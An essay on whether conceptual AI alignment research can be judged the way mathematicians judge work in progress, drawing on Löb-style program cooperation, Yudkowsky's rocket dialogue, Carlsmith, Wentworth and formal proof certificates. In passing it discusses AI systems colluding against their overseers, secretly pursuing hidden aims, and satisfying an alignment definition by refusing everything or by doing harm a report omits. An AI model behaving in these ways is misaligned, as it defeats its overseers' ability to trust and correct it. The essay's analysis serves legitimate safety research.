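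No funder seems to have published an equally detailed review of alignment theory since. Conventional peer review is just beginning at the Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. Its advisory board includes Christiano, Aaronson and Tsimerman.

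## Whether conceptual alignment research can be judged like pure mathematics

Open Philanthropy's reviewers judged MIRI's papers roughly as mathematicians judge an unfinished attack on a conjecture, by asking specialists how impressive the work was. Mathematicians often trust such judgments in their own subject. An argument for extending that trust to conceptual alignment research has three premises:

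1. Mathematicians can judge progress on a problem well before anyone solves it.
2. They can do this because mathematics has precise targets, proofs that people can check, a large community trained in common standards, reuse by people with no stake in the result, and time for digestion.
3. Conceptual alignment research has these features or could acquire them.

If all three are true, people could judge conceptual alignment research in the same way.

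The first premise is only roughly true. Geometers gave Hamilton a prize for the Ricci flow years before Perelman finished the proof, but Bombieri called the 2019 theorem on Jensen polynomials a major breakthrough, and Farmer soon argued that it had no bearing on the Riemann hypothesis. The second premise is an untested guess about causes. Most of the disagreement is about the third.

### The five features

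Some of alignment theory already has precise targets. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites mathematicians to work on open problems, sorted by field. His problem for logicians starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates exactly when it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate.

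Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though they might seem bound to wait for each other forever. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate, so it would be true that both cooperate. The axioms prove this conditional. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that whenever the axioms prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", they also prove the statement itself. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and both programs find it.

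A program that has to stop can search for proofs only up to some length, and Levine asks how high that limit must be. The question is as precise as any about gaps between primes, and other researchers have already checked cooperation proofs of this kind in Lean. The question's relevance to safety is less clear. Levine points out that AI systems able to cooperate this way could also collude against the people they work for.

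Other targets are much vaguer. Some theories of decision-making need counterlogicals, which are claims about what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. For example, an agent may need to ask what would happen if its own program gave a different output. In *Mathematicians are feeling the doom*, a July 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant called many of the field's problems either ill-defined or too hard. The participant argued that because counterlogicals describe situations that cannot exist, somebody has to do philosophy before anyone can list the properties counterlogicals should have. A second participant recalled MIRI's old saying that alignment is less a programming problem than a mathematical one, and a third replied that it is less a mathematical problem than a philosophical one. Mathematicians who have become worried about AI tend to be more hopeful.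 Gamburd quotes Xiaoyu He's view that many unsolved problems in AI safety are "substantively mathematical".

Someone also has to choose good problems, and mathematicians give credit for this. Levine said in the same discussion that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of the open problems in his public collection. An expert who poses a problem usually stakes some reputation on it. The generated problems lack that backing, so people will have to sort through them before the collection can guide anyone.

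A theorem about agents can be judged like any other theorem, but much conceptual alignment research consists of arguments that are not proofs, so Lean cannot check them. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) gives examples of such research, including early proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors and analyses of how training might go wrong.

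The conceptual alignment community is small and young. Carlsmith, a philosopher, notes that there are few experts and few examples of good work, and that researchers disagree about which existing work is good. He asks whose opinion should then count as expert. Mathematicians disagree too, but after years of similar training they nearly always agree on whether a proof is complete.

Reuse is harder to interpret in alignment research than in mathematics. *ARC's research agenda* (2026), a post by a postdoctoral researcher who is moving into AI safety, notes that ARC's method for estimating a random network's average output can also be used to train the network. A forum's automatic filter rejected the post under a rule against AI-written text, so its opinions deserve less weight than a specialist's. If engineers adopted the method to train AI systems more cheaply, they would be the kind of disinterested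 users whose choices mathematicians trust most. Their use would show that the method works, but not that it made anyone safer.

Time is the scarcest of the five. Specialists spent about three years writing out Perelman's argument, and they could have taken ten without serious harm. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the online magazine Transformer, reports that AI safety moves too fast for peer-reviewed journals, and that researchers who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant even to write papers. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that MIRI had mostly given up on completing its technical agenda in time. Money and journals can help a field train people and agree on standards, but they cannot give it more time.

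### Cannonballs and rockets

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, made the best-known case for proving theorems about idealised agents in "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018), a dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but not Newton's mechanics or calculus. Beth belongs to an institute that is trying to work out how to aim a rocket at the Moon. Alfonso thinks engineers should point one at the Moon and steer. Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how fast an imaginary cannon, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, must fire a ball for it to circle the Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody is going to fire a spaceplane out of a cannon.

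The reader can do the calculation that Beth cannot. A falling object drops 4.9 metres in its first second. The Earth's surface curves 4.9 metres below a level line over a distance of about 7.9 kilometres. A ball fired level at 7.9 kilometres a second therefore never gets closer to the ground, and it returns to the cannon after about 84 minutes. Satellites in low orbit travel at nearly that speed, even though the imaginary cannon leaves out almost everything about a real rocket.

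Beth's puzzles stand for MIRI's own. The circling cannonball corresponds to agents that build successors with the same goals, and another puzzle corresponds to uncertainty about mathematical statements, the subject of logical induction. Beth admits that these puzzles may not matter, but she argues that anyone able to plot a course to the Moon would find the cannonball puzzle easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

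She also gives a reason for precision that mathematicians would recognise. If a design is exact enough, one person can say what it would do in some situation, a second can show that it would do something else, and the first can admit the mistake. This happened in Soares and colleagues' work on the shutdown problem, where they could refute a correction that one of them had proposed. People who describe a rocket vaguely can answer any objection by saying that their rocket would not do that. Beth wants to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, and does not expect proofs to make it certain.

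Yudkowsky's dialogue explains his view better than it supports it. He chose a world in which the theorists are on the right track, and readers know this only because they have heard of Newton. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that even in the real history of spaceflight, theory was far from sufficient and many of the other problems were at least as hard. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues, more fundamentally, that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiment, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and predicts that alignment will come the same way. Engineers similarly built steam engines for more than a century before anyone had a theory of them.

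Defenders of theory can answer that when a boiler exploded, other engineers survived to build a better one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues make a similar point about all alignment research in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In most sciences, later results expose earlier mistakes, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anybody finds the mistake. This risk makes a good theory more valuable, but it is not evidence that researchers can find one.

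### Whether the definition fits

The main objection to judging alignment theory like mathematics is that a proof shows that a definition has some property, but not that the definition fits any real AI system. Levine divides the making of an AI system into defining what it should do, measuring success, training, testing and deployment. He imagines a tool that proves inequalities for mathematicians. Because its job was not fully defined, it gives a user a correct formal proof of a weaker statement than the one the user had in mind.

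People who agree that every proof is correct can therefore disagree sharply about what the theorems are worth. For example, according to *ARC's research agenda*, the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi puts the chance that ARC's full plan succeeds close to zero, while his former colleagues usually say 10 to 20 per cent.

Mathematicians have experience judging definitions. In the 1930s, logicians wanted to define what it means to calculate something by following fixed rules. Kurt Gödel used systems of equations, Alonzo Church a notation for functions, and Alan Turing an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The three definitions turned out to cover exactly the same calculations. Turing also argued, step by step, that his machine could do any calculation that a person could do with pencil and paper by following fixed rules. This convinced Gödel, who had doubted Church's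 proposal. Nearly all mathematicians now accept these definitions, although nobody can prove that they match the informal idea of calculation, because that idea is not a mathematical object.

A definition of alignment, or of an agent, could earn acceptance in the same way as the definition of computability. People could check it against clear cases, see whether expected properties follow from it (as they do for logical induction), and see whether researchers who start from different ideas arrive at equivalent definitions. Researchers have proposed several formal definitions of agency, but so far these have not converged as the definitions of computability did in the 1930s.

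This answer covers whether a definition matches an idea, but not whether it matches a physical thing, which pure mathematicians seldom need to know. Nobody can tell from Turing's definition whether a particular computer is broken. Engineers who use the cannonball calculation can measure drag, so they know how much error comes from ignoring the air. To apply the theorems on shutdown to a trained network, someone would have to measure whether its preferences have the structure that Thornley assumes. Unlike the primes, the network has also been selected for passing tests. Developers train it until it scores well, so it may fit a definition wherever they look and depart from it elsewhere.

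### Arguments that nobody can test yet

Carlsmith's essay is about whether AI systems could safely take over alignment research, which depends on whether people can tell good research from bad. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge some work by whether a number goes up or down. In what he calls normal science, they can rely on experiments or formal methods, and he includes mathematics here because its methods of evaluation are strong and well established. In conceptual research, such as philosophy and long-range forecasting, people can only think about a claim and argue over it. He considers humanity's record of evaluating this kind of research much weaker, since disagreements persist for so long.

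He counts mathematics as normal science but lists Garrabrant and colleagues' paper on logical induction as conceptual. These judgments are consistent if they answer different questions. Experts can check by formal methods whether the theorems are correct, but they can only argue about whether the definition helps anyone align an AI system, so the three-premise argument works for part of the paper and fails for the rest. The proofs can earn the same credit as any others, but that credit is little evidence that they help with alignment, which is the purpose the researchers wrote them for.

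Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing which kinds of AI assistance help those people spot the mistakes. He also observes that some conceptual questions become testable later, as several about deceptive AI systems have. Number theorists cannot expect experiments to help in this way with the twin prime conjecture. But Carlsmith worries about cases where people have to decide before an experiment is possible, and in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* he repeats that alignment may need a lot of conceptual research.

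A critic in the online discussion of Carlsmith's essay argued that ordinary science also depends on conceptual work. The critic's example was the time nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal, which is about 1 millisecond in some published sources and about 10 in others. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The critic thought the lower figure actually measured how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells. Carlsmith answered that his categories concern how people evaluate a claim, whatever thinking produced it, and that an experiment could probably test the critic's claim.

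When someone points out a flaw in an argument, other people can usually confirm it, but they can't confirm that nothing is missing. Lean can check that a proof has no gaps, but no comparable check exists for an argument in words.

Bowkis and colleagues, at Britain's AI Security Institute, add that correct pieces of research can combine into a wrong conclusion. They imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. If a reader starts with even odds that the system is safe, and each result is twice as likely if it is, ten independent papers raise the odds of safety to 1,024 to 1. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth little more than one paper, which would raise the odds only to about 2 to 1. Mathematicians judging a framework similarly give more weight to special cases whose proofs have little in common.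 But they can read each proof to see what it assumes, whereas safety papers may share assumptions that nobody has noticed.

### Alice, Bob and the streetlight

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks his field already rewards the wrong things. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) starts with the joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth then imagines two newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when nobody can check. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and changes subject. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. They can see that he has produced something,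 but they cannot easily measure whether he has made anyone safer.

Wentworth also thinks that people who glimpse the hardest part of a problem tend to flinch and turn to an easier version. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

Mathematics has a partial remedy for Alice's situation. Quanta Magazine describes how Peter Sarnak trained Jacob Tsimerman by giving him very hard problems. When Tsimerman returned after a few months with nothing, Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. Sarnak believes that people learn where the difficulties are by failing. This worked because Tsimerman had years of support and a supervisor who could recognise a useful failure, whereas someone on a short grant usually has neither.

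Bob's position has a counterpart in mathematics, where partial results also earn jobs. Tsimerman's proof of a special case of the André–Oort conjecture established him as a researcher a decade before he and his colleagues proved the whole conjecture. Specialists could see that his result supplied something that Jonathan Pila's promising method lacked. Nobody has a similarly clear account of what is still needed to solve alignment, so Bob's funders have much less basis for judging his work.

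One later reviewer of Wentworth's essay said that much of what the essay calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for tractable problems, that most work in many fields is poor, and that Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people entering alignment research. A more favourable reviewer found the description of flinching insightful. But this reviewer thought that people with good taste can do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming at one big problem, and Gowers's theory builders would probably agree.

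Wentworth says he takes it as given that most of the field works this way, and that on his model the easy problems could even be the right ones. His essay is therefore a plausible account of how a field could go wrong, but only weak evidence that this one has. It does suggest a risk in borrowing mathematicians' criteria. Theorems are easy to count, and idealised agents and random networks are where people can prove them, so a funder who rewarded theorems could end up with a field full of researchers doing rigorous work on easy problems.

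### A certificate that nobody understands

Mathematicians who move into AI safety often hope for proofs as well as clearer ideas. Jacob Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that mathematicians could help prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. He wants "a very high level of assurance" because the stakes are high. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that he is leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI.

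Suppose a company publishes a two-page formal definition of alignment and a computer-checked proof that its new system meets the definition. The proof is twenty million lines long, and nobody can explain why the result is true, just as nobody can explain why the Riemann hypothesis would be true.

People would know that, barring a fault in the checking programs, the system as formally described meets the definition for every input the definition covers. No amount of testing could establish this, because even a system that reads only 1,000 words at a time from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible inputs, and the dangerous ones may be extremely rare.

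The lack of an explanation would also matter less than it does in number theory, because people who use an AI system mainly want it to be safe. They would learn something new even from an unexplained answer, whereas almost everyone already believes the Riemann hypothesis.

They would not have learned whether the definition means what they hoped. Suppose it requires that the system never take an action its overseers would reject if they read a full report of it. A system that always refuses to act meets this requirement. So does one that does harm that the formal definition of a "full report" leaves out. Someone who could follow the proof would probably notice, because the proof would repeatedly rely on the refusals or the omission. Mathematicians often discover what a definition really covers by working through proofs that use it. When nobody understands the proof, people lose one of their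 best ways of checking that the definition means what they intended, which Lean cannot check for them.

The theorem would also apply only to the system as described. The real one runs on hardware that can fail, among people and other AI systems that the description may have simplified. If engineers retrained the system slightly, they would not know whether the theorem still held. They might be able to work out which changes were harmless if somebody understood the proof, but without that understanding they would have to search for a new proof after every change.

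Some checks need only the two pages. Researchers could try to prove that the definition rejects several systems that everyone agrees are dangerous, and that it accepts at least one that does useful work. The Liquid Tensor Experiment team tested its definitions in much the same way. Such checks would expose a definition that a system can satisfy by doing nothing. They would be less likely to catch a subtle fault, particularly if an AI system had written the definition too. Bowkis and colleagues warn that training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. They add that AI systems may make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it.

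Reviewers would do best to leave the twenty million lines to the checking programs and spend their time on the two pages. They would then have to judge the definition by thinking and arguing about it, which is the method Carlsmith trusts least.
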